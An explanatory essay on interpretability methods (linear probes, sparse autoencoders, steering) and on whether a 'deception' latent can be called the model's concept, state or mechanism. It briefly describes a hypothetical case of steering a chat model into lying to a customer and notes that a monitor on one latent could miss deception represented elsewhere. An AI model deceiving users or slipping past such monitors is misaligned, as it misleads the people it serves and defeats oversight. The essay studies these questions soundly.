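# Is a sparse-autoencoder latent or a probe direction the model's concept, state or mechanism?

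## Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but the internal workings emerge from training. Researchers rely heavily on two tools to find structure in them. A linear probe yields a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, and a sparse autoencoder yields thousands or millions of units called latents.

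Researchers often give these objects conceptual or psychological names. Calling a direction "the deception concept" treats it as a concept the model has, calling it "the model's fear" treats it as a state the model is in, and calling it "the mechanism of refusal" implies that it produces refusals. Whether an object deserves such a name depends first on what kind of object it is and how researchers obtain it.

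### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Almost all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

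$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that arrive from the layer below. The attention component carries information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can depend on the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to the existing vector at each position. This running sum is the residual stream, and at any layer it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the components so far.

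An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes for one input token at one site. A site is a layer and a component, such as the residual stream after layer 8 or the output of the MLP in layer 8. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation in the residual stream has 768 numbers; larger models have thousands.

An activation with $n$ numbers is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. A direction is a vector $v$ of length one in that space, and the projection of an activation $x$ on it is the number $v \cdot x = v_1x_1 + \dots + v_nx_n$, which measures how far the activation extends along $v$. Single coordinates have no special status in the residual stream, though they would be simpler to study. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the coordinate axes, so one could rotate them, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged.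 The hidden neurons of an MLP do have meaningful axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but a single neuron still often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a model's activation at the last token of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A direction predicts grammatical number if the projection of the activation on it exceeds a threshold whenever the subject is plural. Adding a vector to the activation can also push the model towards the plural, making "are" more probable relative to "is", but that vector need not be the one that predicts number.

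### Training a linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property. To build one for truth, they collect statements labelled true or false, run each through the model, and save the activation at one site and one token, often the full stop. They then fit the classifier to these activations and test it on statements they held back. The language model itself stays unchanged.

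The usual classifier is logistic regression. It computes a probability that the statement is true,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the number $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. The activations with $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ form a flat boundary between the two classes. The vector $w$ points straight across that boundary, and scaled to length one it is the probe's direction.

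A second method needs no training at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

When the examples come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest, the subtraction also cancels whatever the two examples in each pair share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

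Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same activations and labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated property are not at right angles. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose activations have two coordinates. Truth contributes $(1, 0)$ and falsehood $(-1, 0)$, while the unrelated property independently contributes $(0.6, 0.8)$ or its negative. True statements then sit at $(1.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.4, -0.8)$, and false ones at $(-0.4, 0.8)$ and $(-1.6, -0.8)$. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which is the truth direction. When a flat boundary can separate the data cleanly, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Here that boundary gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, about 37 degrees from the truth direction.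 The unrelated property cancels out along this direction, so both true points project to 0.8 and both false points to −0.8.

Although the tilted direction classifies better in this example, the difference of means better shows how truth affects the activations. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, but interventions along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the models' answers. "The probe direction for truth" is therefore an incomplete description unless it names the method used to find the direction.

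### Superposition

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, and their design is based on a conjecture about how networks store information.

An $n$-dimensional space can contain at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks nonetheless represent many more than $n$ properties by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this effect in small networks trained on artificial data. When the input properties were present most of the time, a network represented only the two most important ones, using perpendicular directions. As the properties became sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the network represented more of them than it had dimensions.

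Levine illustrates the error with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Suppose two properties with neighbouring directions are present, each with strength 1. The activation is then the sum of their directions. Projecting it on either direction gives about 1.31 rather than 1, because neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If the two directions are not neighbours, they are 144 degrees apart and the error is larger, with a projection of about 0.19. The scheme works as long as few properties are present together. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

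Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and that methods built to undo superposition can return interpretable results when there is no superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that learns to rebuild activations from one site as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $x$, with its $n$ numbers, into $m$ new numbers, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

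$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $m$ units is a latent. Its activation value on a given token is $f_i(x)$, and the latent is active when that value exceeds zero. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Written out latent by latent, the decoder's equation becomes

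$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,d_m$$

with nearly all the terms equal to zero for any one token. A latent thus involves two vectors. A row of the encoder determines when it is active, a column of the decoder determines what it adds, and the two can point in different directions. In talk of "the direction" of a latent, people usually mean the decoder direction.

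Training runs the language model over a large body of text, collects the activations at the chosen site, and adjusts the SAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and so tends to keep most of them at zero. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a higher value gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Designers typically fix each decoder column at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making every $f_i(x)$ tiny and every decoder column correspondingly long, without reducing the number of active latents. Another common design, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

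Superposition explains why $m$ is normally larger than $n$. If a site holds more properties than it has dimensions, a dictionary with only $n$ entries cannot give each property its own latent. The researcher chooses how much larger to make $m$. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight SAEs for a single site in GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest had 98,304, which is 128 for each coordinate of the activation.

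The SAE's loss rewards a compact reconstruction of the activation. It has no term for meaning or for what later layers do with the activation. Levine therefore asks whether an SAE recovers units that the network uses or imposes a new coordinate system in which the activations are easier to describe. This worry has some practical basis, since an SAE retrained from a different random initialization does not learn all the same latents.

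### How a latent gets its label

Training gives the latents numbers but no labels. To find out what a latent represents, researchers collect the texts on which its activation is highest and look for what those texts have in common. Dictionaries have too many latents for people to do this by hand, so a second language model usually writes the label, a short description of what the texts share. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes giving that model ten documents on which the latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it is inactive, and having it propose a property that separates the two groups. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) also scores the label by having the labelling model predict, from the label alone, which of a fresh set of texts activate the latent, and comparing those predictions with the true activations.

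Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect examples of sparse-autoencoder latents and their labels. One latent labelled "Byzantine Empire" is active on English, French and Spanish passages about the eastern Roman empire, which suggests that it responds to something more general than a particular string of letters. Another is labelled "Something that ends in 'it'". Labels can be wrong or too broad, even when the examples behind them look uniform.

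Peng and colleagues contrast SAEs with probing, where a researcher chooses a concept first and trains a probe to find a matching direction. With an SAE, the researcher starts from a direction and then looks for the concept it represents. In both cases, the evidence linking the concept to the direction is so far a correlation across texts.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Interventions go further, because they change an activation in the middle of the computation and record what happens to the output.

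Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations $x$ while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Anthropic did this with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered chatbot worked the bridge into its responses.

Ablation removes a direction $v$ by replacing $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, which makes the projection on $v$ zero. If a behaviour then disappears, the removed component contributed to it. The behaviour may also survive because the network still holds the same information elsewhere.

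Patching replaces an activation, or its component along one direction, with the one the network computed for a different input. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and then on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They swapped activations from the second run into the first, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

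### The "deception" latent

In a hypothetical case, researchers train an SAE on the residual stream in a middle layer of a chat model. One of its latents activates most strongly on passages in which somebody lies, such as when a husband invents a late meeting, a dealer misrepresents a used car's history, or a spy gives a border guard a cover story. The labelling model compares these passages with others on which the latent is inactive and outputs the label "deception". The label passes its check on new texts.

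The researchers then steer the chat model with the latent's decoder direction. They instruct it to act as a sales assistant and include a note that the car for sale has been in a serious accident. Without steering, the model mentions the accident when a customer asks. When they add the direction, it tells the customer that the car has never had a scratch, and its answers to unrelated questions also become more deceptive.

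Real latents with such labels exist, but the evidence for them is more mixed. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found that latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies that models told in a hidden-role game. The imagined latent, by contrast, is active on lies, its label has passed a test, and adding its direction produces more lies. The question is whether this makes it the model's concept of deception.

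## What is claimed when an internal object is called the concept

If the researchers in the imagined case write "This latent is the model's concept of deception," they are making an identification claim. They are stating what the latent is, which goes beyond reporting a correlation or an effect. Their sentence combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence, and many of these claims come from the words "the" and "is."

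### "The" and uniqueness

The philosopher Bertrand Russell analysed phrases of the form "the F" in his essay "On Denoting" (1905). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) sets out his proposal. "An F is G" means that at least one thing is both F and G. "The F is G" makes the further claim that only one thing is F:

$$\exists x\,\bigl(Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow y = x) \land Gx\bigr)$$

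"The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F, and that thing is G. Possessives plausibly work the same way, since "my father" means "the father of me". "The model's concept of deception" is therefore a definite description too.

Let $Cx$ mean that $x$ is a concept of deception that the model has, and let $\ell$ be the latent. The modest claim that the latent is *a* concept of deception in the model is just $C\ell$. The claim that it is *the* concept is

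$$C\ell \land \forall y\,(Cy \rightarrow y = \ell)$$

The second half is about everything in the network other than $\ell$, so no experiment on $\ell$ alone can establish it. A probe trained at the same site may give a different direction that works just as well. A retrained SAE may contain a different latent with the same label, and a later layer may hold a separate representation.

Some of these rivals differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the length of a vector or the numbering of the latents. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend claiming uniqueness only up to an equivalence class, a group of candidates that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Anyone who calls an object "the" concept should say which differences between candidates they are ignoring.

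Whether a latent is the model's only representation of a concept matters once somebody relies on the claim. If a developer monitors one latent to catch deception, and the model has a second representation of deception elsewhere, the monitor can miss the deception. The word "the" may not itself claim uniqueness, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some recent work treats the contribution of "the" as part of what speakers communicate, not part of the sentence's literal meaning. Joshi and colleagues also concede that "the circuit" may just be a name for the circuit that the researchers found.

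### Four readings of "is"

Saying that a latent "is" the model's concept of deception can mean that the latent correlates with deception, encodes it, represents it, or is identical to the concept of it. Distinguishing between observing a system and changing it helps to rank these readings by the evidence they need. Joshi and colleagues make this distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of associational, interventional and counterfactual questions.

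Let $h$ be the latent's activation value and let $y$ record whether the model's answer is deceptive. An associational question is whether $h$ helps predict $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. An interventional question is what happens to $y$ when the researcher sets $h$ to some value $\tilde{h}$ and lets the rest of the computation run. Pearl writes the resulting distribution of $y$ as $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$.

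A latent can predict deceptive answers even if changing it would have no effect on them. For example, an earlier layer might detect that the user has asked for a sales pitch, and this might both activate the latent and make a deceptive answer more likely.

A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a model that lied to a particular customer would have told the truth if the latent had been inactive. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching cannot settle such questions, because answering them requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems less of an obstacle for networks than for medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change one activation. But the rerun does not provide a tested account of how concepts, as opposed to activations, affect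 one another. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual.

| Reading of "is" | What it claims about the latent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| correlates with | Its activation predicts whether a text involves deception | Associational: labelled texts that played no part in choosing the latent |
| encodes | It carries this information, and the model's later computation depends on it | Interventional: changing the component along its direction changes the output |
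| represents | Its role in the computation is to stand for deception, not for something that accompanies deception | Interventions on cases where deception and its usual companions come apart, and an account of what gives an internal object its content |
| is identical to | The latent and the concept are one and the same thing | All of the above, evidence against rival objects, and a theory on which a concept can be such a thing |

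Many researchers use these terms more loosely than the table does, writing "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can decode the information, an associational result. Even this weakest reading depends on the comparison texts. As Joshi and colleagues point out, if honest passages in a dataset also tend to be formal, the labels "honesty" and "formality" fit the data equally well. A correlation between a latent and a property is therefore relative to the texts compared, and another label may fit a different set better.

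Joshi and colleagues conclude that steering, although it is interventional evidence, shows only that a direction can be used to control behaviour. It does not establish that the direction "represents" a concept, because the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may have the same effect, and steering may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. To make the stronger claim credible, they ask for effects that carry over to new kinds of text, are specific to the concept, and combine properly with the model's other computations.

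The identity reading of the example is false if taken literally. If two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The latent is a unit of the SAE, which the researchers trained after the chat model was finished. If the chat model has a concept of deception, it had that concept before the latent existed. The researchers must mean that the concept is something in the chat model that the latent picks out, presumably the latent's decoder direction or the part of the activation that lies along it.

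Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of interpretability papers implies more than the evidence supports. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the kind of evidence behind each claim and the kind its wording implied. For 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, the wording could imply more than the method supported. The model's instructions gave "This feature represents the concept of deception" as an example of the strongest kind of wording.

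The figure is uncertain, because it falls to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and because seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. The study measured how a reader could interpret the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their findings were right. Still, it gives some reason to think the sentence about the deception latent is typical of the field.

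### Three accounts of concepts

Whether anything in a network could be a concept depends on what concepts are. Interpretability researchers use the word broadly. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, count any human-understandable feature as a concept, including behaviours, tasks, entities and personality traits. Philosophers use the word more narrowly but disagree about what it refers to. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects.

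On the first account, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended, thinking operates on internal symbols, and concepts are the basic symbols from which thoughts are built. Margolis and Laurence give the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and so infers that Dave is taller than Ben. Her beliefs contain symbols for the three people and for the relation "taller than", and the inference works because the same symbols recur across these beliefs. The account also explains how people can build an unbounded number of thoughts from a limited number of concepts.

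The view that concepts are mental representations is the most favorable to the identification claim, because an internal object could be a concept in this sense. But the object would have to be a reusable part of larger representations, and an ability to detect deception in a text does not establish that. Critics add that a system may have no such object. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that plays as though it thinks it should get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content. Similarly, a language model might handle deception competently without any single internal object that stands for deception.

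On the second account, a concept is an ability. The concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny held views of this kind. Some animal research applies a similar standard. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers there often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category.

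If concepts are abilities, researchers would look for the concept of deception in what the model can do, such as recognising unfamiliar kinds of deception and inferring that the victim of a successful deception now believes something false. The latent might help to explain this ability, but it would not be the ability, just as an engine is not the ability to travel at a certain speed. Margolis and Laurence report the standard objection that the ability view explains little about mental processes, which are what interpretability researchers want to understand.

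The third account is that concepts are abstract objects, usually senses in the tradition of Gottlob Frege. A sense is a way of presenting something. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but it can be informative to learn that Orwell is Blair, so the two names have different senses. (Frege himself reserved the word "concept" for what predicates refer to.) Christopher Peacocke counts two concepts as distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one.

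No vector can be a concept in this sense. Suppose GPT-2 Small, with its 768-dimensional residual stream, and a larger model with 4,096 dimensions both have the concept of deception. If the concept were identical to a direction in each model, the two directions would have to be identical, but they have different numbers of coordinates. Peacocke makes the same point about people, who may have different mental representations of the same concept. He adds that there may be concepts nobody will ever acquire, which would have no internal representation anywhere.

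A direction could still be a vehicle for the concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a vehicle, the internal object that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. They trace some of the confusion in the field to the word "feature", which sometimes means a direction in a network and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. "The deception feature" could likewise mean either a direction or deception in the input.

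Defenders of the mental-representation view reply to Peacocke by distinguishing types from tokens. Two speakers can each utter their own instance of the word "chair", and two minds can likewise each contain their own instance of one type of representation. This reply preserves the view but weakens the claim that a direction is the concept. The direction is then one model's instance of the concept, and something must still determine which directions in different models are instances of the same type.

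A formal definition from machine learning also makes concepts abstract. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a pair of a set of sentences $T$ and a set of objects $M$, where $M$ contains exactly the objects that satisfy every sentence in $T$, and $T$ contains exactly the sentences true of every object in $M$. In their example with five objects, the same objects satisfy "zero" and "even", so the definition puts both sentences in one concept. Peacocke's test would separate the two, since learning that zero is even is informative. The formal definition would also separate them if the digit 2 were added to the objects.

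Margolis and Laurence think the dispute is about more than which things deserve the word "concept", because each side also makes claims about how to explain thought. The claim that the deception latent is the model's concept of deception can be literally true only on the mental-representation account. On the other two accounts, researchers could at most find a vehicle for the concept or part of what underlies an ability inside the model.

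### The generality constraint

The mental-representation account requires concepts to be reusable, and the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint makes this requirement testable. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans argued that somebody who can think that $a$ is $F$ must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$, for any other property $G$ they have a concept of, and that $b$ is $F$, for any other object $b$ they can think about. He exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is jealous.

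If a model has the concept of deception, it should be able to handle customers who deceive dealers as well as dealers who deceive customers, nurses who deceive patients, and patients who wrongly suspect that a nurse has deceived them. This suggests a recombination test. Four people make twelve ordered pairs, so with three verbs, such as "deceived", "thanked" and "paid", there are 36 sentences of the form "The dealer deceived the customer". Researchers can find the candidate direction using some of these sentences and test it on the rest.

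The test has to involve an intervention, because a latent that merely detects the topic of deceit would be active on every sentence containing "deceived". Researchers can take the activation for "The dealer deceived the customer" and replace its component along the direction with the one from "The dealer thanked the customer". If the direction is the model's component for deceiving, the model should no longer answer that the customer believes something false, but should still answer that the dealer acted. The same swap should work on held-out sentences.

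Word order shows why the test is demanding. Suppose the model represented a sentence by adding one direction for each of its parts:

$$d_{\text{dealer}} + d_{\text{deceived}} + d_{\text{customer}}$$

The sum is the same whichever of the two is the liar. A model that can distinguish the sentences must represent the roles in some other way, perhaps with separate directions for deceiver and deceived or through the vectors at different token positions. The "deception" latent would then be only part of the mechanism the model uses to process information about deception.

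Published work comes close to this test but does not quite carry it out. Joshi and colleagues review evidence on whether interventions can be combined and find that the answer depends on the type of intervention. Edits to a model's weights to change particular facts do not combine, whereas task vectors, which are differences in weights produced by training on a task, can be added together. They consider it unsettled under what conditions steering vectors combine. Even if steering vectors do combine, that would show only that a model can be steered in two ways at once, for example towards honesty and politeness. It would not show that one component can play the same role in many different thoughts.

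Passing the test would not establish that a particular direction is the concept either. Evans described the structure of thought in terms of abilities and did not insist on a separate internal symbol for each concept. A model could answer correctly for all 36 sentences while using different internal objects for different combinations. It would then satisfy the generality constraint as a condition on abilities, but the direction would still not be the concept.

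### Concept, state and mechanism

Calling the latent a concept also differs from calling it a state of the model or the mechanism of a behaviour. If the chat model accurately summarises a novel about a spy, the latent may be active throughout because the novel is about deception, even though the model is deceiving nobody. This activity is consistent with the latent helping to represent deception, but it gives no reason to say that the model is in a deceptive state.

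A deceptive state would also require an intention. On the standard philosophical view that Williams and colleagues describe, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. The sales assistant could deceive the customer in this sense only if it had intentions, and whether language models have them is controversial. Williams and colleagues also distinguish a proposition from a system's attitude to it, since believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. A latent that is active whenever deception is the subject does not indicate which attitude, if any, the model has. Similarly, finding a direction for fear does not show that the model is afraid.

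The mechanism of a behaviour is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce it. For the lie about the car, it would have to include the parts that retrieve the accident from the note, lead the model to withhold it, and compose the false answer. A single latent at one site could be at most one of these parts. To show that they have found the mechanism, researchers would need to trace how the parts work together, for instance by testing whether a simpler causal model predicts the effects of interventions.

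Either of these claims can be true without the other. The labelled latents in *The Secret Agenda* that stayed inactive during most of a model's lies may still respond to stories about betrayal. Conversely, a direction that reliably switches lying on and off might be part of a mechanism without representing deception, for example by weakening the model's tendency to repeat facts from its instructions.

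### The case for identification

The case for the identification claim is stronger than these distinctions may suggest, because it combines detection with control. Wehner and colleagues describe the usual procedure in representation engineering, a family of methods for controlling models through their internal representations. Researchers identify how a model represents a concept and then steer that representation. If the output changes as expected, they can be more confident that they found the right representation.

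In one example, researchers subtract a model's activations when it is told to lie from its activations when it is told to be honest, then use the resulting direction to make its answers more truthful. The general inference is that a direction that both detects and controls a property is how the model represents that property.

Detection or control alone would be weak evidence, because a probe can read information that the model never uses, and a large enough push on the activations can change behaviour in many ways. Together they are stronger evidence, because an arbitrary direction is unlikely to do both. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a direction chosen for reading a property would be almost perpendicular to an unrelated direction that controlled it. The simplest explanation is that the model uses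 something close to this direction to keep track of the property.

This is an inference to the best explanation, a respectable form of reasoning in science. Its conclusion also explains other results, such as the Byzantine Empire latent being active on passages in three languages. A researcher who always refused to infer representation from detection and control would need to say what further evidence could justify the inference, or give up on finding representations in networks.

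But there may be other reasons why the same direction works for both detection and control. In the honesty example, the two are not independent, because both come from the same contrast between instructions. A direction for "the user has asked for a lie" would distinguish the two sets of activations, and adding it would probably also make the model lie. Detection and control also don't always go together. Marks and Tegmark's two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, but intervening along their directions had effects of different strengths.

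Some researchers avoid the problem by claiming only that a direction helps to predict and steer a model, whether or not it matches anything the model represents. Joshi and colleagues call this standard instrumental adequacy, as opposed to ontological faithfulness, which requires that the description match what is really there. A developer may reasonably settle for instrumental adequacy, but would then have no grounds for calling the direction the model's concept, and would still need a reason to expect it to keep working on new kinds of input.

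### The five premises

Inferring from the experiments that "this latent is the model's concept of deception" requires five premises. "This latent" here means the latent's direction, for the reason given earlier.

1. The model carries information about the property at this site, and its later computation uses that information.
2. The information concerns this property and not a correlate of it.
3. No other object in the model serves equally well.
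4. A concept takes the form of one direction.
5. The object belongs to the model and not to the method that found it.

Detection and control bear most directly on premise 1. Even for that premise, a steering effect does not guarantee that the model normally uses the direction, because steering may push activations to values they never reach on ordinary text.

They provide less evidence about premise 2, because the hypothetical latent's best examples were all lies. Williams and colleagues note that one can deceive without lying, as a footballer does with a feint. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the latent stands for deception or only for lying.

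Premises 3 and 4 concern objects the experiments did not test. Tests of one direction do not compare it with alternatives, and methods that always return a single direction cannot show that a concept needs only one. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that a method's choice of object to represent a concept involves assumptions about the geometry of representations.

Premise 5 can fail even if the direction predicts and steers well, because the method may have imposed the direction, a worry Levine raises about SAEs. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. They suggest that different decompositions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. If so, more data would not show which latent is "the" concept, because the answer would partly depend on what the researcher wanted to explain.

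Which claim remains depends on which premise fails. If premise 1 fails, the latent correlates with deception, but the model may not use it. If only premise 2 fails, the latent represents something, but its label is wrong. If only premise 3 fails, it is one of several representations of deception, and "the" should become "a". If premise 4 fails, the direction may capture part of a larger structure. If premise 5 fails, it may be useful for predicting and controlling the model, but it is not the model's own concept.

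## When a direction represents a property

Premise 1 is that the model carries information about a property at some site and that its later computation uses this information. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns a long philosophical debate about representation into three conditions that researchers can test on a network. A component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the component can misrepresent the property, meaning that it can be wrong about a particular input.

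Premise 1 does not cover misrepresentation, but misrepresentation matters for the identification claim because a component that could never incorrectly indicate whether deception is present would hardly represent deception.

### How to measure the three conditions

Harding measures information with probes. Let $Z$ be the label of a text, deceptive or honest, and let $h$ be the activation. The activations carry this much information about the label:

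$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. If half the texts are deceptive, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, because no classifier can extract information that the activations lack. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on a large set of new texts therefore shows that the activations carry roughly 0.8 bits or more about the label. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might have succeeded.

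Use is a counterfactual matter. The system uses the information if its output would get worse when somebody removed the information from the activation and left everything else alone. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activation. Harding's solution is to train several successful probes that are simple enough to resemble what the later layers could compute, and to treat them as stand-ins. An intervention $a$ removes information about $Z$ if it makes every such probe $g$ less certain:

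$$H\bigl(g(a(h))\bigr) > H\bigl(g(h)\bigr)$$

Editing one property should leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Harding illustrates why with BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us". BERT should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". Suppose researchers erase information about grammatical number and the two verbs become equally probable. This wouldn't be enough to show that BERT uses number, because the same edit may have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, and that alone could explain the result.

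To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the activation towards the correct label and check whether the output improves. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the hypothesis is that an activation misrepresents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. The test is to shift the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. The hypothesis passes if BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical.

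Researchers can only approximate these tests, because they cannot train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding accepts that this makes representation a matter of degree, and suggests comparing each intervention with random interventions that move the activation the same distance.

### Usable and used information

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy mean different things by "representation", and sorted the meanings into three levels. At the lowest level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the middle level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the highest level, the system must actually use the information.

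Information can be present without being in a usable format. For example, the signals leaving the eye contain the information needed to identify an object, but a linear classifier cannot extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. Linear probes are therefore a common test of the middle level, usable format. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since an engineer building a brain-computer interface may only need information that is easy to decode. But the claim that a latent is the model's concept is meant to explain what the model does, so it requires the information to be in use.

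In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) says that a component represents a property only if the system can exploit the component's information about it. This means the system's behaviour can depend on the component in a way that fits the content. For example, someone can exploit a map's information about Toronto's streets if they can navigate with the map, but not if they can only mop up milk with it. Yetman also requires that exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the component plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

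Yetman argues that a successful simple probe is good evidence of exploitability, because a large network can learn anything that a small linear probe can. This seems too quick for a model that has finished training. Its later layers could have learned to respond to the direction, but they may not have, and their weights are now fixed. Yetman's own definition suggests a better test, which is to alter the component and see whether behaviour changes in a way that fits its supposed content.

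### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large this contribution could be. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags don't reflect grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag.

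A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy on the real tags is little evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

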